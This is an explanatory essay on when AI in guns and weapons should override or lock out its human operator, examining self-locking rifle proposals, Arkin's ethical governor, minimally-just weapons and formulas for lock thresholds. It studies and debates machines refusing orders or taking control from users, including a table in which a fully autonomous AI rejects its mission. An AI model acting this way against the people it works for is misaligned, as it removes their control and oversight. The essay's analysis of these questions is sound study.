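# When should an AI system override a person's control of a weapon or other dangerous device?

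## What it means for a machine to override its operator

A machine overrides its operator when it blocks or replaces the operator's command. For example, an emergency brake can stop a car while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. Some researchers would extend this to guns and other dangerous devices. Software would estimate what the user is about to do and disable the device if innocent people were likely to die. Whether that would be an improvement depends heavily on how often the software would be wrong and who would be harmed by its mistakes.

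Suppose a man raises a rifle in a supermarket car park. A camera on the rifle sends images to a small computer that can lock the trigger. The man may be about to shoot the shoppers in front of him, or he may be aiming at another gunman who has already opened fire on them. The two scenes may look much the same through the camera, and the computer has about a second to tell them apart.

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) proposed guns that lock themselves to stop an attacker, using a scenario set at the Walmart in El Paso, Texas. A critical article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, *Researchers Want To Equip Smart Guns With "Ethical AI"* (2021), asked what would happen to an armed citizen who sees the gunman take aim and draws a pistol to stop him. Would the software lock the pistol because a stray bullet seemed more likely than a rescue?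 Would it matter that the gunman had already fired? What if the pistol's camera never picked up the gunman?

The man with the rifle is the operator, meaning the person whose commands the device normally carries out. The people at risk are the shoppers and, if he is a defender, the man himself. Other people, perhaps a manufacturer's engineers or a legislature, wrote the rifle's rules. They decided months earlier, without seeing this car park, what would count as a reason to lock. A rifle that refuses the man is still carrying out their instructions, so the conflict is ultimately between people, some of whom are absent. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) responds to the objection that a programmed machine cannot really disobey anyone by arguing that it disobeys its user, not its developers.

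### Four responses

Software that has classed a use as wrongful can respond in four ways, which take progressively more control from the operator. A warning, such as a tone or a light, takes none, and he may carry on. Alerting others also leaves him able to fire, but it brings in people with power over him, usually the police, and he may not know that they are coming. In the El Paso scenario, the AI has both locked the rifle and notified the Texas Rangers. A mistaken alert can itself do harm by sending officers after the wrong person.

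A lock-out only stops the device from working, while a takeover acts in the operator's place, as when a car steers itself back into its lane. For a rifle, a full takeover would mean the software picked the target and fired.

One real device, the Smart Protector 303T, carries out part of this sequence. It is a launcher for police and soldiers that fires less-lethal projectiles, which can still cause permanent injury if they hit someone's head. According to the product page from its maker, FN Herstal (*FN SMART PROTECTOR®*), a camera on the launcher detects human heads and draws a virtual safety zone around each one. If the operator aims at a head, the system first sounds a tone and shows a light. If he keeps aiming there, the trigger locks until he points the launcher elsewhere. FN Herstal says the delay is under a tenth of a second.

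A lock-out, which stops a device from operating, is usually the cautious choice because most machines are safe when stopped. Someone who doesn't know what a table saw is about to do should cut the power. But locking a gun carried for self-defence can endanger the person carrying it. Suppose a man with a rifle is facing a killer in a car park. The rifle may be his only protection, and he is worse off if it locks than if he had never had it. Without it, he would have hidden or run. He stepped into the open because he was counting on the rifle to fire, and by the time it locks, it is too late for him to change his plan.

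The officer with the Smart Protector can get around the override by lowering his aim to a leg. The man in the car park has no similar option if the lock depends on his presumed intentions. He needs a human overrule, in which a person cancels the machine override. If the operator can do this, so can an attacker, but if only someone at a remote desk can do it, that person has to understand the scene in the same second that the computer had.

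### Two kinds of error

A false lock-out occurs when the system blocks a lawful or necessary use, such as when a defender's rifle will not fire. A missed intervention occurs when the system allows a wrongful use, such as when the software misclassifies an attacker as a defender. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A rifle that locks on weak evidence will stop more attackers but also prevent more defenders from firing. Requiring overwhelming evidence before the rifle locks has the opposite effect.

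If the system fails to lock a rifle when it should, the victims are roughly where an ordinary rifle would have left them, unless they had relied on the lock to protect them. But locking the rifle by mistake can kill someone whom an ordinary rifle would have saved.

How many mistakes of each kind occur also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the uses the system examines that are wrongful. Owners fire rifles at ranges and on hunts, and very few ever aim at a crowd. When wrongful uses are that rare, almost every use the system examines is innocent, and even a low error rate on innocent uses can produce more false lock-outs than justified ones. Designers partly control the base rate by choosing when the check runs. If it runs only when the barrel points at a person, it skips most range shooting and hunting, and wrongful uses make up a larger share of what remains. Self-defence also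 makes up a larger share, and those are the cases where a false lock-out is deadliest.

### Identity and purpose

Personalised guns, which fire only for authorised users, are already on sale. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* describes one, the LNK9, which reads a fingerprint in the grip or takes a PIN and can store up to fifty authorised prints. The check has a definite answer, since the finger either matches a stored print or does not, and a maker can test it repeatedly before selling any pistols. Even so, buyers worry about false lock-outs. In a Johns Hopkins survey cited in the article, 70 percent of respondents had concerns about whether the technology would work when needed.

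An identity check stops only people who aren't authorized to use the weapon. Inside Science reports that a mass shooting in Aurora, Colorado, inspired Kai Kloepfer, a teenager from nearby Boulder, to build a prototype gun with a fingerprint scanner. Such a scanner keeps a thief or a child from firing the gun, but it doesn't stop an attacker who uses his own.

The man in the car park passes any identity check whether he is an attacker or a defender. The difference is his intent, which no sensor can measure directly. The software has to infer it from where he points the rifle, who else is armed, and what happened a minute ago, possibly before the camera was running. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their own proposal requires the guarding AI to be able to come to know or believe what the human intends.

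Checks on the shot itself fall between checks on the user's identity and checks on the user's purpose. The Smart Protector checks where the launcher points, and Smart Shooter's SMASH rifle sight checks whether the shot will hit. A British soldier told Janes that the sight releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army expands SMASH 2000LE fire control systems* (2026) describes a $10.7 million award to equip more American soldiers with it against small drones. If the attacker used a sight like that, it could only make him more accurate.

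No deployed weapon is known to judge its user's purpose. The Smart Protector comes closest, but its lock would engage when the weapon is aimed at anyone's head, whether attacker or bystander. It is also barely in service. The Brussels Times article *Belgium approves purchase of 'less lethal' weapons with smart cameras* gave 1 March 2026 as the date for first deliveries to the Belgian defence ministry, with an evaluation phase to follow. In October 2026, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF's report *FN Herstal präsentiert Waffe mit KI-Gesichtssperre*, Belgian police units were still using the version without AI.

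### Levels of disobedience

Robotics researchers use the term "intelligent disobedience" for refusing a command because obeying would cause harm. The model is a guide dog that stays on the kerb when its handler says go, because it has seen a car coming that the handler has not. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who may obey or refuse, when the two have different information about the consequences. In the car park, the person may well know more than the software. As Bearing Arms complained, software in a gun would have far less information than the owner gets from their eyes and ears.

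Mirsky classifies intelligent disobedience by how much autonomy the machine already has, on a scale that extends the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the machine normally does | What disobedience would look like |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | A factory arm repeats a fixed sequence without sensing anything | None is possible, though a faulty motor that stops the arm may look like refusal |
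| L1, support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| L2, occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleans by itself but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses an order to continue when a small animal is in its path |
| L3, limited autonomy | A surgical robot sutures by itself and calls the surgeon for anything unexpected | It pauses the surgeon's own suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
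| L4, full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence, and supervisors can redirect it | It breaks a constraint, such as a ban on entering a safety zone, in an emergency |
| L5, full autonomy | A digital agronomist runs a farm without oversight | It rejects its mission and turns the farm over to a different kind of plant |

For weapons, the important step is from L2 to L3. At L2 the machine refuses to do something itself, as the vacuum does when it stays where it is. At L3 it takes control back from the human user, which Mirsky calls the exact opposite of a self-driving car handing control to its driver. A guide dog reaches L3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. The table doesn't include a gun, but a rifle that locks to prevent a shot is closer to L3 than to L2. Although the rifle only refuses to fire, the shot is the shooter's act, much as the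 stitching is the surgeon's, so a machine that stops it takes control from the shooter.

Mirsky finds L3 disobedience mainly in vehicles and attributes this to navigation's clear goals, settled rules and reliable sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health are harder because the machine has to model human intent with few clear rules and little feedback. A rifle that judges the shooter's purpose would face the same difficulty and have only seconds to decide.

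A model by Mirsky and Peter Stone, which the 2025 paper restates, has five steps. The machine holds a standing goal, such as keeping people safe. It interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, and checks that plan against the goal. If the two conflict, it mediates by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or overriding the command. For a guide robot, the plan is usually clear, because the handler wants to cross the road. For the rifle, the plan would be harder to infer, yet the decision would depend almost entirely on it, and asking for clarification is not much use when an attacker can lie.

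Mirsky also assumes that the machine and its human teammate fully share their objectives, and recommends exploring disobedience in cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving to domains like law enforcement. The attacker in the car park does not share the objectives built into his rifle. The scale can still describe what a self-locking rifle would do, but the reasons for welcoming a guide dog's refusal do not apply to the rifle.

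### Harm through inaction

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", offers one reason for a device to concern itself with its user's crimes. The law forbids a robot to hurt anyone or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" (quoted in Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. Together, the two laws oblige a robot to defy its user when that is necessary to protect a third person.

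A narrower rule forbids the machine only to do harm itself. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had AI models write rules for robots from images of risky situations, and one of the results tells the robot to "avoid actions that could cause harm". Under that rule much depends on whose act the shot is. If it is the man's, the rifle has harmed nobody and has no reason to lock. If it counts as the rifle's own, the rifle may never fire at anyone, and self-defence is gone. Neither reading separates the attacker from the defender. (The same list tells the robot to seek assistance when a situation becomes unsafe, so a machine under it might still alert the police.)

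Asimov's clause calls for locking the rifle against the attacker, since leaving the trigger free would allow the shoppers to come to harm. When the defender holds the rifle, the clause contradicts itself, because firing injures the gunman and locking lets him go on killing. Sermanet and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure the patient. Their automatic procedure for amending rules relaxes the law to favour minimising harm. This removes the contradiction, but the rifle's software must then correctly estimate who will die under each choice.

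### What the neighbouring evidence can show

No fielded weapon performs the central task, so nobody can count its mistakes, and the evidence has to come from related questions. A simulated gun can show that a rule produces the intended lock when the facts it is given are true. But the programmer supplies those facts, so the simulation cannot show how often a camera would get them wrong. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how accurate the software would have to be, at a given base rate, for overriding to save more lives than obeying. Accuracy alone does not settle whether even a correct block is permissible or who is responsible for an incorrect one, so the evidence on those questions is moral and legal argument.

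Experiments and surveys can establish what people accept from a machine that overrides someone, though participants imagining an emergency are in no danger and may respond differently in a real one. Tests of AI models come closest to the question of the operator's purpose, because they present a model with an operator who intends harm. However, when a test describes the scene in words, the model doesn't have to interpret shaky footage.

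Deployed systems provide real error counts, but for easier tasks. Weapon-detection software has to recognise a gun, which is simpler than judging why someone is holding it. Some cars and aircraft override their operators within seconds, but they rarely act against what the operator intends, since few operators want to crash. Personalised guns and remote disabling are relevant to whether owners will trust a lock and who gets to control it.

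## Designs and simulations of weapons that can refuse to fire

The self-locking rifle in the El Paso scenario exists only as a logic program on a laptop. Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State gave a description of a shooting to an automated theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules, and used it to work out whether the gun had to lock. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a design for software that checks an armed robot's shots against the laws of war. In 2018 Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian defence researchers, proposed a much simpler block that would keep a weapon from striking a hospital or a surrendering soldier. None of this work got beyond paper and simulation, so it is mainly useful for showing what information such a weapon would need.

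### The El Paso scenario

In the scenario, the AI is already running while the gunman drives to Walmart. It has information that there is an assault rifle in his car and that he is allowed to use it only for a few purposes and in a few places. In the car park, it locks the rifle as soon as he tries to fire it or even get it into position. Killing anyone with the gun is unethical, except perhaps in self-defence, which the AI has ruled out. Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain how it does so.

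If the gunman then turns to a knife, the Texas Rangers may shoot him. AI guards their guns too, but it leaves them working because the shot satisfies the doctrine of double effect, a principle from the Middle Ages for acts that do both good and harm. The doctrine allows someone to cause harm that he foresees, as long as he neither intends the harm nor uses it to bring about the good, and the good is large enough. In the Rensselaer version, an action complies if it meets all of these clauses:

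1. No rule forbids the action.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, written γ.
3. The agent (a) intends only the good effects and (b) intends none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good effects.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that he did not have to act.

An officer who welcomed the chance to kill would fail clause 5. To check this clause, software would have to reason about what the officer would have preferred in circumstances that never arose. Bringsjord and colleagues found this reasoning too difficult to formalise and left it for later, so neither of their simulations includes clause 5.

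Two of the same researchers, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, had already put the other clauses into logic. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), they tested them on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for two people. Switching it to a side track would save them but kill a third person standing there, and pushing that third person into its path would also save them. The program had to permit switching the trolley and reject pushing the person.

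The difference came from clause 4, under which the program deletes every statement about the person who dies and checks whether the other two still survive. Switching the trolley saves them even if nobody is on the side track, so in that case the death is a side effect. In the push case, the trolley hits them if there is nobody to push, so the death is the means of saving them. The check took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

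A defensive shot would also pass the same deletion test. With the gunman deleted, the shoppers still survive, so his death counts as a side effect of saving them. But a robber's shot at a security guard would pass too, because with the guard deleted the robber still gets the money. Clause 4 therefore does little to separate attackers from defenders, and the distinction depends mostly on net benefit and intention.

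Requiring a net benefit causes trouble in the most ordinary kind of self-defence, where a man kills his only attacker to save his own life. In the trolley simulations, each death counted as minus one and γ was 0.5, so leaving one person dead instead of two was enough. In the self-defence case, one person dies either way, so the net benefit is zero and clause 2 would keep the man's gun locked. Designers could give the attacker's life less weight, but the software would first have to identify the attacker. The Rensselaer simulation of a justified shooting avoids this problem by setting one gunman against four officers.

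The formal clauses also treat missing information unevenly. A shot passes clause 1 if the software cannot prove that a rule forbids it, and clause 3(b) if the software cannot prove that the shooter intends harm. A shot by a stranger about whom the software has no information would therefore pass both. The formal version of clause 3(a) instead requires proof that the shooter intends at least one good effect large enough on its own to satisfy clause 2, so an honest defender's shot would fail if the software had no information about the defender's reasons.

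### Two proofs

To prove that a shot is wrong, the prover needs a statement of why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues chose the view that killing an innocent person is wrong because it prevents that person from pursuing any of their remaining goals. They wrote the rule in the form $\Phi \to \mathbf{O}(a, \neg\alpha)$, which means that if action $\alpha$, done by person $a$, would leave an innocent person unable to pursue any goal ($\Phi$), then $a$ ought not to do $\alpha$.

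The rule depends on a definition of "preventing". One person prevents another from reaching a goal by a certain action when:

- he knows that the other person wants the goal and intends to reach it;
- he knows that the other person intends to do something that will achieve it unless he steps in;
- he knows that his own action will block the goal; and
- he performs that action.

In the car park, the gunman meets this definition if he knows a shopper plans to load her car and drive home, knows that shooting her will stop her, and shoots. To apply it, the software has to know what the gunman wants and what he knows about the plans of the people in front of him. A man firing into a crowd probably hasn't thought about any one shopper's goals, so he fits the definition only if a programmer assumes he knows them.

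The Rensselaer rules forbid preventing someone from reaching their goals unless the doctrine of double effect allows an exception. In the first simulation, the prover showed that the gunman's shot was impermissible and failed to prove that an exception applied, so the gun locked. This took less than a second on an Apple laptop without special optimisation. In the second, an officer's shot killed the gunman and saved four members of law enforcement. The prover took three seconds to show that the officer's gun must not lock.

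Because of the order of these steps, once the software has found a reason to lock the gun, the gun stays locked unless the software can also prove an exception. Proving the exception was the slow part, and a defender in the car park might have about a second. Faster computers and better code would shorten the wait, but describing a real scene would take far more statements than the trolley problems, which needed fewer than forty each.

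Speed also has a more fundamental limit. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their logic is undecidable, meaning no procedure can settle every question put to it. A prover may search for a long time without finding a proof or showing that none exists. A working gun would therefore need a deadline, and if the prover found no proof in time, the gun would lock even if a proof of the defender's innocence existed.

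### The missing step from camera to intention

Both simulations skipped the hardest part, which is working out who is innocent and what each person intends. The programmers gave the prover this information, and it drew the right conclusions. The results do show that one set of clauses can lock one gun and release another.

Bringsjord and colleagues require the guarding AI to know both the human's intentions and whether the act is permissible. They adapted these requirements from the 2017 paper, in which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied them to software. That paper describes two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and would have hit the dog anyway. The cars behave identically, so only access to their intentions can show which one complies with the doctrine.

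That access is easy for some software, such as a planning program, which has an explicit goal that an inspector can read. The opposite extreme is what the 2017 paper calls a black box, which takes in information and produces actions without revealing anything in between. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call such systems "impossible to verify". An inspector could ask one what it intends, but would have to trust the answer. A man with a rifle is also a black box in this sense, and he has more reason to lie than most software does.

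The trolley simulations also inferred the agent's intentions from its duties. Given that the agent ought to save the two people on the track and believed this, the program concluded that it intended to save them. That inference works for a machine built to do its duty, but if it were applied to a mass shooter who knew that killing was wrong, the program would conclude that he meant no harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord said that the 2017 system also had no mechanism for handling uncertainty and that they were working on a probabilistic version. A camera in a car park could at best indicate that a person is probably an attacker, and someone would then have to decide how probable is enough. Cars that shut down for drunk drivers, which Bringsjord and colleagues also recommend, avoid this problem because blood-alcohol level can be measured.

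A press release on Newswise stated that the simulations showed AI perceiving a human's intent and surroundings in 2.3 seconds, but the paper reports no perception, and its times are the ones given above. The release also quotes Bringsjord as hoping that machines which, by "ironclad logic, cannot do wrong" will replace some police officers. But a proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so if the software mistakes the defender for the attacker, it will lock the wrong gun even if its logic is flawless. Even a sympathetic article, The Next Web's *Researchers propose 'ethically correct AI' for smart guns* (2021), called it a leap of faith to assume that an AI could learn to tell a home invasion from domestic violence.

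Designers must also decide whose rules the gun should apply. Bringsjord and colleagues consider having the AI enforce only the law, which already prohibits mass shootings, and say their methods would work for this. They prefer ethics because local laws may depart wildly from what they call standard Occidental ethical theories. A gun that applies an ethical theory instead could refuse a shot that local law allows, on the authority of whoever chose the theory.

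### Guns without the AI, and guns with the AI removed

Bringsjord and colleagues answer two objections. One is that attackers will use guns without any AI. The brothers who attacked the Paris magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 had rifles that someone had bought legally in Slovakia, modified and smuggled into France. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that the guarding AI need not be in the gun. The brothers still had to cross Paris with their weapons, and in a city full of sensors, an AI that noticed them could have obstructed their journey in many ways. The Next Web's suggestions include locking doors, stopping lifts, changing traffic lights and sending people alerts.

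This reply gives up the main attraction of the original idea, which is that a lock in the gun can stop the shot itself. An AI in the city can only hinder the man carrying an ordinary rifle or call the police, and it first has to find the rifle inside a moving car somewhere in Paris. Systems that look for weapons exist, and a later section covers their record, but the simulations add no evidence about how well they work. The proposal is now for citywide surveillance instead of a lock in the gun, so it needs its own evidence.

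The other objection is that hackers will remove the AI. Bringsjord and colleagues respond by pointing to their earlier work on building ethics into hardware that nobody can alter. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015) argued that ethical control would be "dangerously brittle" at any level of software above the operating system. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes the same idea as a permanent base layer, on which engineers can add or remove other functions without changing the ethics.

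A permanent layer would help against someone who tries to delete the rules, but not against someone who feeds them false facts, for example by covering the camera. Owners also keep their guns for years, and a gunsmith can replace the mechanical parts. Permanence would also prevent makers from correcting mistakes in guns they had already sold, such as a net-benefit rule that locked out lone defenders. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that hacking is a "very real challenge" that needs a longer discussion.

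### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's software supervises an armed robot, such as a drone, that proposes its own shots. A component called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, checks each proposal before the weapon can act on it. People still give the robot orders, but the governor can stop it from carrying them out. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) ask whether an armed robot may refuse an unethical order and answer "an unequivocal yes", because soldiers too must obey only lawful orders.

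Arkin's final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an online survey in which 59 percent of participants said that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion.

The governor applies two sets of rules. Forbidding constraints come mostly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Obligating constraints come from the orders for a particular mission and might, for example, require the robot to engage enemy convoys inside a marked zone. The robot may use lethal force only if doing so breaks no forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint requires it. Arkin and colleagues want every killing to trace back to an instruction that a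 named person accepted.

The robot's sensors first classify the target and estimate how certain the classification is. That certainty must reach a threshold that planners set before the mission. The governor then turns the scene into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with its constraints. If the shot fails this check, the governor replaces it with a non-lethal action and reports which constraint was responsible. If the shot passes, the software searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to bystanders.

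Arkin's group tried this with a simulated drone whose software included a governor that could block a strike. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario resembled a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In another scenario, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The software found a release point that would spare both buildings, and it approved the strike although the blast might kill the people in the taxi. The group invented the weapon effects and the scale for weighing civilian harm for the demonstration.

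As with the Rensselaer gun, accurate perception was assumed. Arkin's design is more realistic because it accounts for uncertainty, but a threshold is only useful if the certainty figure is right. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies people and situations correctly when the right category depends so much on context. A man carrying a rifle at a funeral could be a fighter or a relative firing a salute.

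Arkin's idea still appears in arms control proposals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an enemy's aggression, so a country could not use them to strike first. It cites Arkin's governor as a way to check a weapon's behaviour against constraints, along with work from 2020 that found several technical challenges still unsolved. Other countries would also need assurance that nobody was building replacement weapons without the constraint. The Rensselaer proposal faces a similar problem with ordinary rifles, which have no such constraint.

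### The two-person overrule

The responsibility advisor, which handles the robot's interactions with its human commanders, is the part of Arkin's work most relevant to a self-locking gun. Before a mission, it shows the operator each obligating constraint in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept the constraints one at a time and then type his name. During the mission, the advisor explains any refusal and manages human overrides.

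Arkin and colleagues base their position on overrides on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguishes four attitudes to the laws of war. People may ignore the laws whenever they calculate that the benefits favour it, let them erode because the cause seems urgent, keep them whatever the consequences, or set them aside only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the robot to keep the laws whatever the consequences. They might let a human invoke the exception for catastrophe, but never the machine. A commander who invokes it turns the robot into an extension of himself and takes full responsibility for what it does.

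The overrule can work in either direction, which gives four cases:

| Governor's decision | Human overrule | Result | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire | Nobody |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire despite the refusal | Two authorised people |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire | Nobody |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire | The operator alone |

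The operator can stop an approved shot at once, as with an emergency stop, without reading any explanation first. Making the weapon fire after a refusal is deliberately slow. The advisor lists each constraint that the shot would violate, explains why, and offers expert opinions on similar cases. If the operator wants more detail, the advisor traces its explanation as far back as the relevant law of war. The operator must tick off each violation to show that he has understood it.

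The operator also needs a second person, ideally his immediate superior, to authorise the overrule. The system requires separate coded messages from two authorised sources, in the right order, and neither message may come from the robot's launching platform. It then logs the overrule, notifies US military lawyers and international authorities, and shows a final warning before the operator can fire. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped notifying the lawyers would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

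Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the overrule and say it may be wise to leave it out, so that operators never get the opportunity to break the laws of war. The system could then err only by not firing. This is often tolerable for a drone, because it has no life to lose and, according to Arkin and colleagues, should put civilian lives above its own survival. But they also expect robots to defend soldiers under attack, and a wrongful refusal could be fatal for those soldiers. The man in the car park has no superior to call, and he could not read a list of violations while someone was shooting at him.

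The logic of the four cases also creates a danger. Arkin and colleagues build it from an exclusive-or, so the overrule reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses the overrule to stop a strike that the governor has approved, and a moment later a bus pulls up and the governor switches to "do not fire". If the overrule is still on, it reverses the refusal and the weapon can fire. Separate controls for stopping and firing would remove the danger. Arkin did mention a big red "don't shoot" button, alongside the overrule for firing, to Communications of the ACM.

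Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor and tested it only lightly. In their feasibility experiment, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user preparing for a mission. The first scenario was the cemetery, and the second came from video footage in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents and was then instructed to kill the one who was only wounded. In both, the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether real operators would obey the law more often after reading them, and they did not test the two-person overrule. When Communications of the ACM asked Arkin whether the US Defense Department would use the system, he replied that "you never really know".

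### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of an approach they think is wrong. They call it "maximally-just" because it is designed to reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including whether the harm to civilians is proportionate. They would rather have people choose the targets, as they do now, and have the weapon carry out their orders unless it detects something on a short, hard-coded list of things it must never hit. The list covers protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals and religious sites, and signs of surrender.

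For example, a crew might aim a guided bomb at a warehouse. On the way down, the bomb's camera detects a large red cross on the roof that was not in the target data. The bomb then overrides the crew's order, switches to a failsafe such as aborting the strike, and records the event for later review.

Galliott and Scholz oppose broader moral reasoning partly because a machine that has to weigh more interests has more chances to make a fatal mistake. A weapon that only holds back cannot choose a new victim, but it can leave troops without a strike they were counting on, which Galliott and Scholz do not discuss. They also doubt that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, can cope with open environments such as roads and battlefields, or explain their decisions afterwards. Their examples of failure include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing sexual and racist messages soon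 after its release in 2016. That evidence is old, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

Some of Galliott and Scholz's other reasons hold up better today. Operators who leave difficult decisions to a machine may lose the ability to make them, and then be unable to take over when it fails. A weapon that loses its radio link may have to run everything on its own small computer, which matters if the weapon is cheap enough to be disposable. A short list is also easier to inspect. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and Galliott and Scholz say that adding their block to an existing weapon would require a review too. They suggest that the ability to recognise protected objects could become a recommended standard.

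An enemy could defeat the block by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, a war crime, and that investigators could expose it by comparing suspicious sites with the Red Cross's own records. Their stronger answer is that the block responds only to the *unexpected* presence of a protected object. If planners know about the cross and have concluded that it is a trick, they can account for it in the targeting process, and the weapon will not refuse to fire.

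If planners can program the weapon to expect a false red cross and fire anyway, they can do the same with a real one. The block would catch mistakes and late changes, such as an ambulance that arrives after the bomb has left the aircraft, but it would not stop a commander who has knowingly chosen a hospital. Galliott and Scholz open their case with school shootings and attacks using stolen police guns, but their weapon would do little to prevent them. Unless the car park is on a list of protected places, the rifle in it would fire for both the attacker and the defender.

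An enemy could also fool image recognition with small changes to an object's surface that a person would overlook. Such changes could make a weapon detect a red cross that people cannot see, or miss a real one. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. They reply that another team repeated the test with software that first has to find the sign in the scene, and this software recognised the stop sign every time. The original experimenters had cropped the images perfectly by hand, which a weapon in flight could not do.

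This is a fair criticism of one experiment, but it does not show that the weapon would be safe. The second team's title claimed only that such detectors "Aren't (Currently) Fooled", and Galliott and Scholz agree that more research is needed. They also propose publishing the code and training images so that researchers everywhere can test and harden them. That would give poorer countries access to the block, but anyone who wanted to fool it could practise on an exact copy.

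In *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the constitutional lawyer Zaid Al-Ali applies a similarly narrow idea to hand-held guns. He argues for "limited-target firearms", which would refuse to fire at blatantly illegal targets. His example is a soldier who panics and aims at a shadow, and whose rifle locks because it recognises a child. Al-Ali offers no prototype. He concedes that lighting, posture or a partly hidden body could cause the gun to misidentify a target, and he wants governments to fund experiments before they impose any requirements. Identifying the target is easier than judging the shooter's purpose, but a gun that checks only the target can block a justified shot. If the attacker in a school is himself a child, for example, the rifle of the officer sent to stop him might lock.

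| Design | What it must perceive | What it blocks | Who can overrule it | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-locking gun (Bringsjord and colleagues) | The shooter's intentions, who is innocent, and whether a double-effect exception applies | Any shot that it proves wrong and cannot prove an exception for | Nobody; the design includes no human overrule | Two proofs on a laptop, from facts the programmers supplied |
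| Ethical governor and responsibility advisor (Arkin and colleagues) | The type of target, with a measure of certainty, and what is nearby | Shots that break a forbidding constraint or that no obligating constraint calls for | Two authorised people to make it fire; the operator alone to stop it | Simulated drone missions, and pre-mission screens with an experimenter as the user |
| Minimally-just weapon (Galliott and Scholz) | Protected symbols and places, and signs of surrender | Strikes where one of these appears unexpectedly | Nobody after launch; planners can declare a protected object expected beforehand | Nothing; the article reports no prototype |

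## Formal models: when overriding saves more lives than obeying

Locking rifles saves lives overall only if the attackers it stops would have killed more people than the locked-out defenders would have saved. That comparison gives a formula for how likely it must be that the user is an attacker before the software locks the rifle. Nobody has measured the formula's inputs for a real gun, so every worked example assumes them.

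### How sure the software has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that a use is wrongful, given everything the software has seen. Let $V$ be the expected number of innocent deaths if a wrongful use goes ahead, and $D$ the expected number if the gun blocks a lawful use. (The gunman's own death doesn't count in either.) Leaving the trigger free costs $pV$ lives on average, and locking it costs $(1-p)D$. Locking is therefore better when

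$$pV > (1-p)D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{D}{D+V}.$$

Suppose $D$ is 0.25, so that one in four blocked lawful uses leads to an innocent person's death. If an attacker would kill one person, the threshold for locking the gun is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. If he would kill five, it falls to about 0.05. At that threshold, the gun would lock when its user was 94 percent likely to be a defender.

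Many people would find that hard to accept, partly because some moral and legal arguments treat a death that a machine causes as worse than one it fails to prevent. A designer who agrees can multiply $D$ by a weight $w$, which changes the threshold to $wD/(wD+V)$. With $D$ still at 0.25, the thresholds are:

| Deaths if an attack proceeds | $w = 1$ | $w = 4$ | $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
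| $V = 5$ | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The choice of the weight $w$ affects the decision about as much as the camera data does. If five lives are at stake and the estimated chance that a man is an attacker is 20 percent, the gun should lock when $w$ is 1 or 4 and stay unlocked when $w$ is 10.

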